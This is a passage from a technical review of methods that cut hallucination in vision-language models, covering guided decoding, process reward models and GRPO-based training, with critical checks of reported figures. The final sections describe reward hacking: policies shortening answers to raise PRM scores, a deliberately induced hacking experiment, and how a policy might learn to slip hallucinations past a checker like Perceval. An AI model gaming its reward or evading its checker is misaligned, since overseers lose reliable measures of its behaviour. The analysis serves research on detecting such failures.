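| GPT-4o picks from 30 | 27.1% | 5.2% | 45% | 65.3% |
| CLIP-guided | 28.4% | 5.5% | 49% | 66.1% |
| Tree search | 25.9% | 4.7% | 37% | 67.3% |
| VisVM | 26.2% | 4.6% | 39% | 66.8% |

VisVM reduced hallucination on both CHAIR and MMHal-Bench while the captions covered more objects, so the reduction didn't come from leaving things out. With two other VLMs, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image also fell, from 35.0% to 27.0% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 30.8% to 24.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B, and coverage rose for both.

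Tree search did about as well as VisVM but took roughly seven times as much computation. VisVM's advantage is therefore mostly efficiency, because it learns in advance what tree search has to recompute for every image. Both VisVM and CLIP-guided search still take considerably longer than greedy decoding.

The benefit of looking ahead is harder to establish. VisVM led CLIP-guided search by 2.2 points, or 11 of 500 captions, though it also led by 2.4 and 2.8 points with the other two VLMs. In a more controlled test, VisVM and CLIP each picked one sentence from the same six candidates, and the VLM finished the description by greedy decoding. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image was 30.9% after VisVM's choice and 31.6% after CLIP's, a difference of three or four captions. This test alone is weak evidence of an advantage, though small advantages could add up over a whole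 description.

Ten people also compared descriptions of 200 images without knowing which method had produced them:

| Comparison | VisVM preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 75.8% | 5.4% | 18.8% |
| CLIP-guided | 62.4% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o picks from 30 | 60.2% | 9.6% | 30.2% |
| Tree search | 44.9% | 15.2% | 39.9% |

When GPT-4o judged descriptions of 1,000 images, VisVM also beat greedy decoding, but by a smaller margin, winning 61.5% of the time. The result against tree search was close to a tie. All these judgments concern overall quality, so a richer description could win even if it wasn't more truthful.

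Some test images may also have been in VisVM's training data. The 9,215 training images come from MSCOCO's 2017 training set of about 118,000, and so do the images in the preference tests. Unless the group removed duplicates, about 8% of the preference images should overlap, or some 16 of the 200 that people judged. The CHAIR images come from the 2014 validation set, most of which the 2017 release moved into the training set, so about 34 of the 500 should overlap. Greedy decoding would have produced hallucinations in the descriptions of only about 11 of those, while VisVM reduced the number of descriptions with hallucinations by 31. Overlap could therefore have inflated the CHAIR result slightly but can't explain it.

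### Training the VLM on its own selected captions

Wang and colleagues next used VisVM to produce better training data. They used VisVM-guided search to generate one description for each of the 9,215 image-prompt pairs, then fine-tuned the VLM on these descriptions. As controls, they did the same with descriptions from greedy decoding and from CLIP-guided search. The figures are for the fine-tuned models without search.

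| Source of the training captions | LLaVA-Next-7B, captions with an absent object | Qwen2-VL-7B, captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.4% | 30.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| CLIP-guided | 26.0% | 23.6% |
| VisVM | 22.6% | 21.4% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary captions changed little, so the improvement came from selecting the captions. LLaVA-Next fine-tuned on the selected captions hallucinated in 22.6% of its captions, compared with 26.2% for the original model guided by VisVM, and it needs no extra computation per caption. But the comparison doesn't include coverage, so the fine-tuned models may also describe less of each image.

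The paper reports overall improvements of 10.8% for LLaVA-Next and 7.3% for Qwen2-VL, averaged across hallucination measures and accuracy benchmarks. On the seven accuracy benchmarks, the gains were 5.5% and 1.8%, so most of Qwen2-VL's overall improvement came from lower hallucination. MathVista scores rose by 3.8 and 2.9 points, even though the training data contained only image descriptions.

### Separate rewards for precision and recall

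A scorer that only penalises false objects does not reward the VLM for mentioning real ones. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues addressed this in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (ICCV 2025) with two rewards, one for precision (the share of mentioned objects that are in the image) and one for recall (the share of objects in the image that the description mentions).

The precision reward comes from PaliGemma, a small VLM that the group fine-tuned on pairs of answers with and without hallucinations. It picked the better answer in 82% of held-out pairs, and in 68% of pairs from a collection it hadn't trained on. The recall reward needs no training. An object detector lists what is in the image, and a language tool extracts the nouns from the description. The reward is the number of nouns that match a detected object, divided by the number of detected objects. The published formula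 could give credit to both "boat" and "ship" for the same boat.

A weight w between 0 and 1 combines the two:

score = w × precision reward + (1 − w) × recall reward

Suppose one candidate continuation has a precision reward of 0.9 and a recall reward of 0.2, and a second, more detailed one has 0.6 for both. With a w of 1, the first scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6. With a w of 0.5, the second does, 0.60 to 0.55. Users can change w for each request without retraining. The group suggests that someone with impaired vision might want high precision, while a developer producing training captions might accept more errors for more detail.

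After every sentence, the system scores 30 candidates, each together with the text so far, and keeps the best. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM from 2023, this gave the following results on MSCOCO images:

| Setting | Share of mentioned objects absent | Captions with an absent object | Recall | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.1% | 48.9% | 81.3% | 90 |
| w = 1 | 4.5% | 18.2% | 76.0% | 96 |
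| w = 0.75 | 4.8% | 19.3% | 76.8% | 96 |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 78.6% | 98 |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 32.6% | 81.6% | 105 |
| w = 0 | 24.2% | 73.4% | 85.2% | 109 |

Using only the precision reward removed about 70% of the false mentions but lowered recall by 5.3 points. With a w of 0.25, recall matched that of greedy decoding and the rate of false mentions was about half as high. Captions were longer than the greedy ones at every setting, so brevity doesn't explain the reduction. Using only the recall reward made hallucination much worse, because it rewarded the VLM for naming many objects without penalizing invented ones.

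### Why choosing each sentence helps more here

The group also varied how often it applied the scorer. Choosing among five candidates after each sentence produced fewer hallucinations than choosing among 30 complete captions. But in the reasoning experiments by Ong and colleagues, scoring whole answers worked better than guiding the steps.

The difference makes sense if errors in descriptions are mostly local. Suppose a caption has five sentences, each sentence independently has a 50% chance of containing a hallucination, and the scorer never makes a mistake. A complete caption is free of hallucinations 3% of the time, so there is a 39% chance that all 30 captions contain at least one. If the VLM instead writes five candidates for each sentence, there is a 15% chance that some sentence has no truthful candidate, and the VLM writes 25 sentences instead of 150. Combining the best-looking steps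 works less well in a mathematics problem, because a step can be true and plausible without helping to solve it.

More computation doesn't help without a good scorer. Beam search, which keeps the 30 most probable versions of the text, took LLaVA-1.5 about 15 seconds per caption and left the share of absent objects at 15.7%. Reward-guided decoding with 30 candidates took about as long but lowered the share to 4.5%. With 10 candidates, it took 6.8 seconds and lowered the share to 5.8%. Greedy decoding took 1.35 seconds.

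### Intervening at the start of a phrase

A sentence can contain several claims, so *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into smaller units of meaning called "phases", usually phrases between punctuation marks or conjunctions. In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinated words were most common at the start of a phase. The group explains that the VLM has to introduce something new there and connect it to the image.

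The peak may also partly reflect grammar. The measure counts hallucinated objects as a share of all words in a given position, so it will be higher wherever phrases tend to name objects. In either case, it makes sense to intervene before the VLM has named the object. A control experiment supports this. When the intervention began at a random point in the first half of the phase, 33.6% of captions contained a hallucination, compared with 20.1% when it began at the start.

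The method, Phase-wise Self-Reward Decoding, trains its scorer without human labels:

1. LLaVA-1.5-7B describes images under normal conditions, with noise added to the image, and with a prompt that encourages speculation.
2. The same VLM sees the clean image and judges whether each phrase matches it.
3. The group fine-tunes a CLIP model to give matching phrases higher similarity to the image than false ones. Pairs count for more when the VLM was confident in its judgments.

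The VLM's labels agreed with AMBER's automatic checker on 87% of 3,407 samples. Having the VLM judge each phrase during decoding would be too slow, so the group trains a small scorer to do it instead.

At the start of each phrase, the decoder tries the five most probable first tokens and scores the resulting phrases. If none passes a threshold, it applies contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of words that the VLM would also choose for a distorted image. It strengthens this correction until a phrase passes or the strength reaches a limit. If no phrase passes, it keeps the highest-scoring uncorrected phrase.

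On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR score fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, the 50% reduction reported in the abstract. The share of captions with any hallucination fell from 36.4% to 20.1%, and coverage fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 76% to 49%.

The group also measured whether hallucinations accumulate as a caption gets longer. From one phase to the next, the hallucination rate rose by an average of 0.35 percentage points for the unmodified VLM and 0.07 with the method. This is a fivefold difference, though the paper describes it as sevenfold. It still fits the idea that early false statements make later ones more likely.

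When the group replaced their trained scorer with plain CLIP similarity, results worsened, with CHAIR rising to 8.7% and coverage falling to 41.7%. Plain CLIP had moderately reduced hallucination in the VisVM experiments, but there it was used to choose between whole sentences from a different VLM.

### Deleting a phrase and trying again

The methods above use a separate model as the scorer. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) instead train the VLM to check its own phrases as it writes. Their method, REVERSE, adds three special tokens to the VLM's vocabulary. One marks the start of a phrase about the image, and the other two mark its end, labelling the phrase either "confident" or "unconfident".

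To teach the VLM when to use these tokens, the group took LLaVA-1.5's training data and used simple rules and GPT-4o-mini to create false versions of the answers. The resulting dataset has 6.8 million question-answer pairs, about 2.9 million of which contain hallucinations. Each false answer ends right after the "unconfident" token. The training objective ignores the words inside a false phrase, so the VLM learns to flag such phrases without learning to write them.

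During writing, the system reads the probability of the "unconfident" token at the end of each phrase. Suppose a VLM describes a kitchen with "a stove and a cat", but there is no cat. The procedure is:

1. If the probability for "a cat" exceeds a threshold such as 0.003, the system deletes the phrase and returns to the end of "a stove", the last confident phrase.
2. The VLM tries again with more randomness, and the system can add a hint to the prompt that lists the suspicious phrase.
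3. If several attempts fail, the system goes back to the end of the previous sentence, since the cause may lie earlier in the text.
4. If the attempts run out, it returns the description with a notice that it contains a possible hallucination.

The notice is an advantage over best-candidate selection, which gives the user no sign when every candidate is bad. Perceval, the PRM by Min and colleagues, also cuts a text at the error and has the VLM continue, but with a separate scorer.

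The threshold is low because the VLM rarely gives the "unconfident" token a high probability, even after a false phrase. Lowering the threshold further makes the system stricter. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of MSCOCO captions that mention an object not in the image fell from 50.0% to 37.0% at a threshold of 0.003, and to 13.6% at 0.0003.

### How much of the gain comes from saying less

The stricter setting lowered AMBER's coverage score. Three of the groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, so their results are roughly comparable, although their baselines differ slightly.

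| Method | CHAIR | Captions with a hallucination | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, as reported by Wu's and Zhang's groups | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Unmodified, as reported by Mañas's group | 7.6% | 31.8% | 49.3% |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.003 | 6.0% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.0003 | 4.0% | 10.2% | 26.9% |
| Phase-wise Self-Reward | 3.9% | 20.1% | 48.2% |
| Two rewards, w = 1 | 3.4% | 15.9% | 52.4% |
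| Two rewards, w = 0.75 | 3.2% | 17.3% | 56.7% |
| Two rewards, w = 0.5 | 4.4% | 25.4% | 60.8% |

The strict version of REVERSE has the fewest captions with a hallucination, but it leaves out almost half of the objects that the unmodified VLM mentioned, so much of its apparent gain comes from mentioning fewer objects. At the milder threshold, coverage rose slightly and hallucination fell by six points, a smaller but more convincing improvement.

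Zhang and colleagues write that their method, Phase-wise Self-Reward, outperforms earlier ones that work during decoding. They compare it with the two-reward method only at a w of 0.5. At 0.75 or 1, the two-reward method does better on all three measures in the table. Phase-wise Self-Reward has the advantage of needing no human preference data.

Its effect on coverage also varies by VLM. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, coverage rose by 2.6 points while CHAIR fell from 6.7% to 4.7%. With LLaVA-Next-7B, CHAIR fell from 7.1% to 4.7%, but coverage dropped from 55.8% to 45.3%. The paper calls this a slight reduction, but the captions mentioned nearly a fifth fewer of the annotated objects. In an ablation without contrastive decoding, only 14.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained a hallucination, but coverage fell to 41.7%.

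### Rewards that resemble the test

A method can also look better than it is because its reward measures almost the same thing as the benchmark. The recall reward is the clearest case, since it works like AMBER's coverage measure except that the list of objects comes from a detector instead of annotators. At a low w, the method is therefore optimising something close to coverage itself.

The gain is real despite this, since the captions do mention more of the annotated objects. Mañas and colleagues also measured the detector's precision on MSCOCO at 63% and its recall at 56%, so the system can't simply be reproducing the benchmark's answers. But a VLM might learn nothing about colours, numbers or positions from this reward, and neither CHAIR nor AMBER's caption test would reveal the failure. The group acknowledges that it dealt only with objects because they are the easiest to check automatically.

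They also found that success on one kind of hallucination test doesn't guarantee success on another. LLaVA-RLHF and VCD, two earlier methods whose developers had tested them with questions about images, produced more hallucinations in captions than greedy decoding did.

VisVM's reward is less similar to its tests, because CLIP compares the meaning of a whole sentence with the image and doesn't use a list of objects. VisVM's improvement on MMHal-Bench, whose questions also cover attributes and relations, suggests that the benefit isn't limited to the objects that CHAIR counts. However, the scores from the MMHal-Bench judge are not very repeatable. Human preferences are independent of both CLIP and CHAIR, but they don't measure truthfulness alone.

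Phase-wise Self-Reward has a similar problem, since the VLM labels the data for the scorer that later corrects it. If LLaVA-1.5 can't recognise a certain misreading, it will label that misreading as correct. The 87% agreement with AMBER's checker is reassuring only for objects, because the checker covers nothing else.

The most direct check is to have people count false statements of every kind in the selected descriptions. Gunjal's group did this, but their study is the oldest of the five and used only 50 images. A larger test of this kind, using sentence-level guidance, would be more informative than another CHAIR result.

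### Newer models and the cost of guidance

Most of these experiments used VLMs from 2023 and 2024, which hallucinate often and have plenty of room for improvement. To address this concern, Mañas and colleagues applied their rewards, without retraining them, to two newer models. One was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which its developers had already trained on preference data that covered visual accuracy.

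| VLM | Share of mentioned objects absent, greedy | With w = 1 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.1% | 4.5% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 5.8% | 4.4% | 25% |
| SmolVLM-2-2.2B | 6.1% | 4.3% | 29% |

The method still helped, but much less. All three VLMs ended up at about 4.4%, which may be near the limit of what this scorer can detect. With Llama and w = 0.5, the rate was 4.8% and recall was unchanged, so the smaller gain didn't require leaving out detail.

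REVERSE shows a similar decline. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a sample of LLaVA's data as a baseline and compared it with a version trained for REVERSE. On AMBER, the share of captions with a hallucination fell only from 35.9% for the baseline to 34.4% for REVERSE, and on MSCOCO images it fell from 45.8% to 39.4%.

Whether a VLM can supply its own reward may also depend on the VLM. Zhang's group used the scorer built from LLaVA-1.5's judgments for LLaVA-Next and InstructBLIP as well. A scorer built from LLaVA-Next's own judgments brought no substantial gain, and InstructBLIP was poor at recognising its own hallucinations. The group takes this as evidence that its scorer generalises well, and the results in other VLMs support that. But it also means self-reward in the strict sense worked mainly for the LLaVA-1.5 family.

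In caption experiments by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL still often mentioned absent objects, and scorers trained on altered captions failed at choosing among complete captions. None of the guided decoding studies tested a VLM as recent as Qwen3-VL, so it is unclear whether these scorers would have done better at choosing each sentence as the caption was written.

The benefits of guidance also have to justify the extra time it takes for every caption. With 30 candidates per sentence, the two-reward method took 11 times as long as greedy decoding, and at its strictest setting Phase-wise Self-Reward took four times as long as M3ID, a simpler decoding method. Fine-tuning does most of its extra computation once, before the VLM is used. In the comparison by Zhang's group, a VLM fine-tuned on preference data from RLAIF-V hallucinated in 16.0% of AMBER captions and covered 50.2% of the objects, nearly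 the same as the two-reward method with a w of 1. The fine-tuned VLM needs only one candidate per sentence.

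## Training models with step-level rewards

Step scores can also be used to train the policy model itself, so that it doesn't need a scorer when in use. VisVM did this by fine-tuning VLMs on selected captions. Most newer work on reasoning uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or a scorer rewards them, and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely. RLHF-V (2023), an early method aimed at hallucination, had people correct the hallucinated segments of a VLM's answers and gave the corrected segments extra weight in training. Current methods use automatic scores instead of human corrections, and the ones below all build on GRPO.

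### How GRPO assigns credit

For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers from the policy model. A program typically gives an answer a reward R of 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i compares its reward with those of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative one. GRPO limits how far each update can move a token's probability, and usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself.

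Suppose the VLM writes four answers to the yes-or-no version of the cylinder problem. The first reads the figure correctly and answers "yes", which is right. The second invents the hole but also answers "yes". The last two read the figure correctly, make arithmetic slips and answer "no". The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The sentence about the hole gets the same +1 as the sound steps, so training makes the VLM more likely to write such a sentence. The correct descriptions of the figure in the last two answers get −1.

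Some of this averages out over many questions, because misreadings lead to wrong answers more often than correct readings do, but that doesn't help with hallucinations that leave the answer right. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the VLM learns nothing from the question, no matter how many false statements the answers contain.

### Penalising hallucinated words with Perceval

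Perceval, the PRM by Min and colleagues, gives hallucinated words less credit than the rest of the answer. Its training questions come mainly from visual search, where the task is to find a small object in a large image. Qwen2.5-VL wrote three answers to each question, a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the misreadings, and Perceval learned to imitate these checks. During reinforcement learning, it works as follows:

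1. Perceval reads the image, the question and an answer, and writes an analysis of each claim about the image.
2. It then outputs a list of the false claims, copied word for word, or states that the response is correct.
3. A program finds the copied words in the answer and marks their tokens.
4. Unmarked tokens keep the answer's advantage A. Marked tokens get A − α|A|.

The group set α to 0.1, so a hallucination gets 0.9 times the credit in a successful answer and 1.1 times the penalty in a failed one. In the example above, the sentence about the hole gets +0.9 instead of +1, so training still makes it more likely.

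The penalty matters more when the same hallucination also appears in failed answers. If the hallucination occurs once with an advantage of +1 and once with −1, the two updates roughly cancel under plain GRPO, while Perceval leaves a net −0.2. But the penalty is proportional to |A|, which is zero when all the answers in a group get the same reward, so Perceval can't discourage hallucinations on questions that the VLM always gets right.

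### Results against plain GRPO

Min's group trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL with plain GRPO and with Perceval. In the Perceval runs, they used it only on the perception questions and used plain GRPO on the mathematics questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | 3B, plain GRPO | 3B, Perceval | 7B, plain GRPO | 7B, Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 80.10 | 83.25 | 84.29 | 86.39 |
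| BLINK | 49.13 | 48.75 | 53.55 | 54.49 |
| MMStar | 55.3 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| MME-RealWorld | 46.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision | 23.36 | 26.32 | 27.96 | 30.92 |
| MathVista | 65.1 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ChartQA | 83.32 | 86.48 | 85.16 | 84.44 |

Perceval improved 14 of the 16 results, which is unlikely to be luck, but most of the gains are small. V*, a visual search test, has only 191 images, so its gains amount to six images for the 3B model and four for the 7B model. Plain GRPO had already raised V* scores by about 19 points for the 3B model and 22 for the 7B model. The 3B model got slightly worse on BLINK, as did the 7B model on ChartQA.

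The gain of about three points on MathVision is more surprising, since Perceval never scored an answer to a mathematics question. Min and colleagues suggest that better perception also helps with problems that include figures. That is plausible, but the scores are consistent with testing on a subset of 304 questions, where three points is about nine questions.

These benchmarks all count correct answers, and none is a dedicated hallucination test. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found that answer accuracy is not a reliable measure of whether each reasoning step is faithful to the image. Perceval's training penalises hallucinated words directly, so it probably reduces them, but the size of that effect is unknown.

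The strength of the penalty matters a good deal. These results are for the 3B model:

| Benchmark | α = 0 (plain GRPO) | α = 0.03 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 80.10 | 81.68 | 83.25 | 78.53 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.17 | 63.09 | 64.92 | 61.78 |
| MathVision | 23.36 | 22.70 | 26.32 | 22.04 |
| ChartQA | 83.32 | 84.44 | 85.04 | 84.56 |

With α at 0.3, the model did worse than with plain GRPO on three of the four benchmarks. The group attributes this to Perceval flagging whole phrases, so that a heavy penalty also falls on harmless words such as articles and prepositions. False alarms would do similar damage. The group compared the settings on benchmarks that also appear in the main results, which probably makes 0.1 look slightly better than it is. With α at 0.1, the 3B model scores 85.04 on ChartQA in this comparison but 86.48 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain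 the difference.

### Cutting an answer off at the error

Perceval can also correct answers after training. When it flags a claim, the system deletes that claim and everything after it, and the policy model continues from the remaining text. This repeats until Perceval finds no more errors or the number of attempts reaches a limit k. In the cylinder problem, the system would keep step 1, delete the claim about the hole and everything after it, and let the policy model try again.

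The group tested this with the 3B model it had trained and compared it with majority voting over k answers:

| k | V*, voting | V*, truncation | BLINK, voting | BLINK, truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.34% | 87.96% | 48.24% | 49.13% |
| 8 | 85.86% | 87.96% | 48.41% | 49.25% |
| 16 | 85.86% | 89.53% | 48.41% | 49.45% |

On V*, truncation at k = 16 was correct on seven more images than voting. Voting stopped improving after eight answers, possibly because the samples shared the same misreadings. On BLINK, voting did slightly worse than the model's single answer (48.75%), so truncation's lead over voting there means little. Truncation improved on the single answer by only 0.7 points.

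A second version adds a hint after the cut that states the correction, for example that the mug is not on the brick. This version did no better overall than plain truncation. Min's group suspects that the policy model was trained on too few examples of reflection to use the hint.

The comparison counts attempts rather than computation. Perceval has to write an analysis after every attempt, while voting needs no scorer. But truncation saves some computation by stopping early when Perceval finds no errors and by reusing the text before an error.

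### URSA's smaller reward for suspicious answers

The simplest way to use a PRM in GRPO is to add its scores to the reward. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*, the paper that introduced URSA, tried this in two ways. One version added an answer's average step score to its outcome reward, and the other gave each step its own score. Both ended with lower accuracy than plain GRPO on 500 held-out questions, and the policy model's answers became shorter, with fewer steps.

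URSA calls this reward hacking and traces the shortening to the PRM's training labels. In wrong solutions, steps after the first error are rarely labeled correct, so the PRM learned to give late steps lower scores in general. A policy model can then raise its score by writing fewer of them. URSA also reports that the PRM stayed about as good at choosing among answers and spotting errors throughout training. It concludes that the PRM's absolute scores were unreliable as rewards, but that sudden drops between steps were still informative.

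Its method, PS-GRPO, uses only those drops. For each answer, it computes the largest relative fall from one step score to the next:

δ = largest value of (score of step j − score of step j+1) / score of step j

A right answer gets a reward of 1 if δ is below 0.3, and 0.5 otherwise, while a wrong answer gets 0. If the PRM scores the first two steps of the cylinder solution 0.95 and 0.10, δ is 0.89, so the right answer, "yes", gets a reward of 0.5.

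This rule may miss a misreading in the first step, because there is no earlier score to compare it with. For example, scores of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09 are all low but contain no large drop. This is a weakness for image problems, where solutions often begin by describing the figure.

With 15,000 training questions, PS-GRPO raised URSA-8B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 54.7% to 58.2%. The team puts the relative improvement at 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for plain GRPO on the same data. The size of the deduction matters here too. Giving suspicious right answers no reward lowered the average to 56.3%, about what plain GRPO achieved, while deductions of 0.3 and 0.7 gave 57.9% and 57.5%. These results all measure answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the drops PS-GRPO penalised came from misreadings or faulty inferences.

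### PaLMR's gate for faithful perception

Li, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, go further and withhold the whole reward from an answer that fails a test of visual faithfulness. Their training set has 4,728 questions from 19 areas, including geometry, charts and photographs. For each question, Gemini wrote a detailed description of the image, and the group selected a reference answer from several samples by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. During training, a judge model, Qwen3-30B, compares each new answer with the reference and decides which is more faithful to the facts in the description. The reward is

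R = V × (0.9 × answer score + 0.1 × format score)

where V is 1 if the new answer wins the comparison and 0 if it loses. (The published formula swaps the two weights, but the text makes clear that the smaller one belongs to the format.)

V is a single verdict on the whole answer, so PaLMR isn't a PRM in the strict sense. PaLMR uses comparisons because the judge was unreliable when rating one answer at a time. In a check on 100 answers to geometry problems, judges agreed with people on visual errors more often when comparing pairs, and the best judge agreed in over 88% of cases. But a comparison sets only a relative standard, so an answer with one hallucination can pass if the reference has two.

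The designs differ most in how they treat a right answer that contains a hallucination. The table shows the designs applied to the four answers above and to a second group of four right answers, one of which contains the hole. Each scorer is assumed to notice the hole and make no mistakes.

| Method | Advantage of the hole, two of four answers right | Advantage of the hole, all four right |
|---|---|---|
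| Plain GRPO | +1.00 | 0 |
| Perceval | +0.90 | 0 |
| URSA's PS-GRPO | +0.30 | −1.73 |
| PaLMR | −0.74 | −1.73 |

Only PaLMR discourages the invented hole in both groups, and Perceval discourages it in neither. But PS-GRPO and PaLMR apply these numbers to the entire answer, so the correct reading of the cylinder's dimensions gets the same −1.73 as the hole. Perceval changes the credit only for the words it flags. A false alarm therefore does much more harm under PaLMR, because an answer with no errors loses its reward.

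PaLMR's tests include HallusionBench, the benchmark that pairs images with edited versions:

| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | PaLMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.1% | 70.1% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.5% | 75.3% | 75.2% |

With the 7B model, PaLMR scored 4.2 points higher than plain GRPO on HallusionBench. This is the best sign from any of these designs that a perception reward reduces hallucination on an outside test. However, PaLMR also beat plain GRPO by 1.1 to 1.6 points on three of the other four benchmarks, so part of the lead may come from a general improvement. The HallusionBench score also doesn't count false statements in the model's reasoning.

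The advantage disappeared with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. PaLMR attributes this to the reference answers, which come from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If nearly every new answer beats its reference, V is almost always 1 and the method reduces to plain GRPO. This explanation seems likely, and it means the references would have to improve along with the policy model.

The group also tried two softer rewards. One added a bonus of 0.5 to answers that were both right and visually faithful, and the other gave visual faithfulness a weight of 0.2 in the total. Both scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than the gate on MathVerse but lower on MMStar. According to the paper, the softer rewards increase hallucination, but its table for this comparison leaves out HallusionBench.

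### Matching results to steps already labelled

Running a scorer during training takes a lot of compute because it has to check every sampled answer. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) avoids this by reusing existing labels. For each training question, it takes one solution from VisualPRM400K and keeps only the steps labelled correct as the reference. The policy model must state a result at the end of every step, and simple rules compare these results with those in the reference. Numbers must match within a tolerance, formulas after simplification, and short texts after their form is standardised. The step reward is the share of the answer's steps that match, in the same order as in the reference.

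A wrong answer in the right format gets a total reward of 0.10. A right answer gets 0.35 if no steps match and up to 1.21 if all do. If only two of the four steps in the cylinder solution match, the solution gets 0.78, so the hole would lower its reward.

The rules compare results, not statements, so a step that describes a hole but ends with the correct volume would still match. As the authors acknowledge, a valid solution by another route can also lose credit because its intermediate results aren't in the reference. The reference steps are only as reliable as VisualPRM400K's Monte Carlo labels, which can mark a hallucination as correct.

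The formula also seems to encourage shortcuts, since leaving out steps might raise the reward. Because the step reward is an average, an answer with a single step that states only the final result could score as well as a complete solution. The authors do point out that padding an answer with irrelevant steps can't raise the reward.

StructReward raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL on four benchmarks from 50.8% to 54.4% for the 2B model, from 60.3% to 64.4% for the 4B model and from 66.2% to 70.6% for the 8B model. The step reward's contribution to these gains is unclear because the training also included imitating 5,000 written solutions, judging answers and finding planted errors, and the baseline scores come from the models before any of this training. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points without the planted errors and by 0.9 points without the judging exercises, but the paper tests neither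 a version with plain GRPO nor one without the step reward. It also does not test for hallucination.

### Scoring steps by what follows them

*ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) computes fresh Monte Carlo scores during training instead of using them to train a PRM. The current policy model generates four continuations from each step, and the reward is based on the average score over up to six steps. Unlike the scores from a fixed PRM, these scores stay in line with the policy model as it changes.

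The experiments used videos, not still images. All the trained versions below started from Qwen3-VL-8B and the same round of imitation learning:

| Version | Average accuracy on four video benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 56.30% |
| After imitation only | 53.83% |
| GRPO with final-answer reward | 57.55% |
| GRPO with both rewards | 57.91% |
| GRPO with step reward only | 59.72% |

These results, unlike StructReward's, isolate the effect of the reward. The step reward outperformed the final-answer reward by 2.2 points, with its largest lead on VideoMathQA (31.67% accuracy versus 27.86%).

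The drawback is the extra computation. A single question can take 96 continuations, with four answers per question, six steps per answer and four continuations per step. The authors acknowledge that this may cancel out the savings from not training a PRM.

Like all Monte Carlo labels, these scores miss hallucinations that don't prevent a correct final answer. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the steps describe the video correctly, and the group didn't test whether they do.

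### When the reward rises and the answers don't improve

Reward hacking is a greater danger in training than in Best-of-N, because training changes the policy model in whatever direction raises the score. A main form of reward hacking in multimodal models is guessing from language without using the image, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A PRM that reads text better than images, as VisualPRM does, could reward this guessing.

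Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately induced reward hacking using rewards for whole answers. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B on questions about safe and risky images with a reward that checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. The reward rose steadily, but a much larger judge model not used in training rated the answers almost one point lower, on a scale of 0 to 10, than those from before reinforcement learning. The judge classified 42.6% of the answers as reward hacking, and the share was higher among those whose reward had gone up.

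Yao and colleagues' most relevant experiment for PRMs added a reward for visual evidence. A program used keywords to check whether the answer mentioned the right things. This made hacking more common at all four model sizes, since a model can name an object without having looked at it. For the 2B model, the rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. With a VLM as the checker, on questions about charts, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual rewards help only if the checker is reliable. The keyword result is sound evidence for this, but the chart result is weaker because the task changed along with the checker, and the VLM that gave the rewards also measured the hacking.

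### Why Perceval's flagged rate can't rule out hacking

The evidence against reward hacking with Perceval has the same weakness. During training, the share of answers in which Perceval found a hallucination fell at first and then levelled off. Min's group argues that this plateau confirms real improvement, because the share would have fallen further if the policy model had been learning to get hallucinations past Perceval.

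But the flagged share depends on Perceval's eyesight as well as on the answers:

flagged share = hallucinating answers × detection rate + other answers × false alarm rate

Suppose that 40% of answers contain a hallucination at the start of training, and that Perceval detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 35% of all answers. If it later flags 24%, the true share may have fallen to 25%, with Perceval as accurate as before. The curve would look the same if the true share were still 40% but the policy model now made misreadings of which Perceval detected only 52%.

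The plateau in the flagged share doesn't distinguish real improvement from reward hacking. Hacking can level off too, once the policy model has dropped the errors that Perceval can detect and kept the others. A steady fall wouldn't distinguish them either, since complete success would also produce one. The flagged share would drop as well if the answers contained fewer claims about the image.

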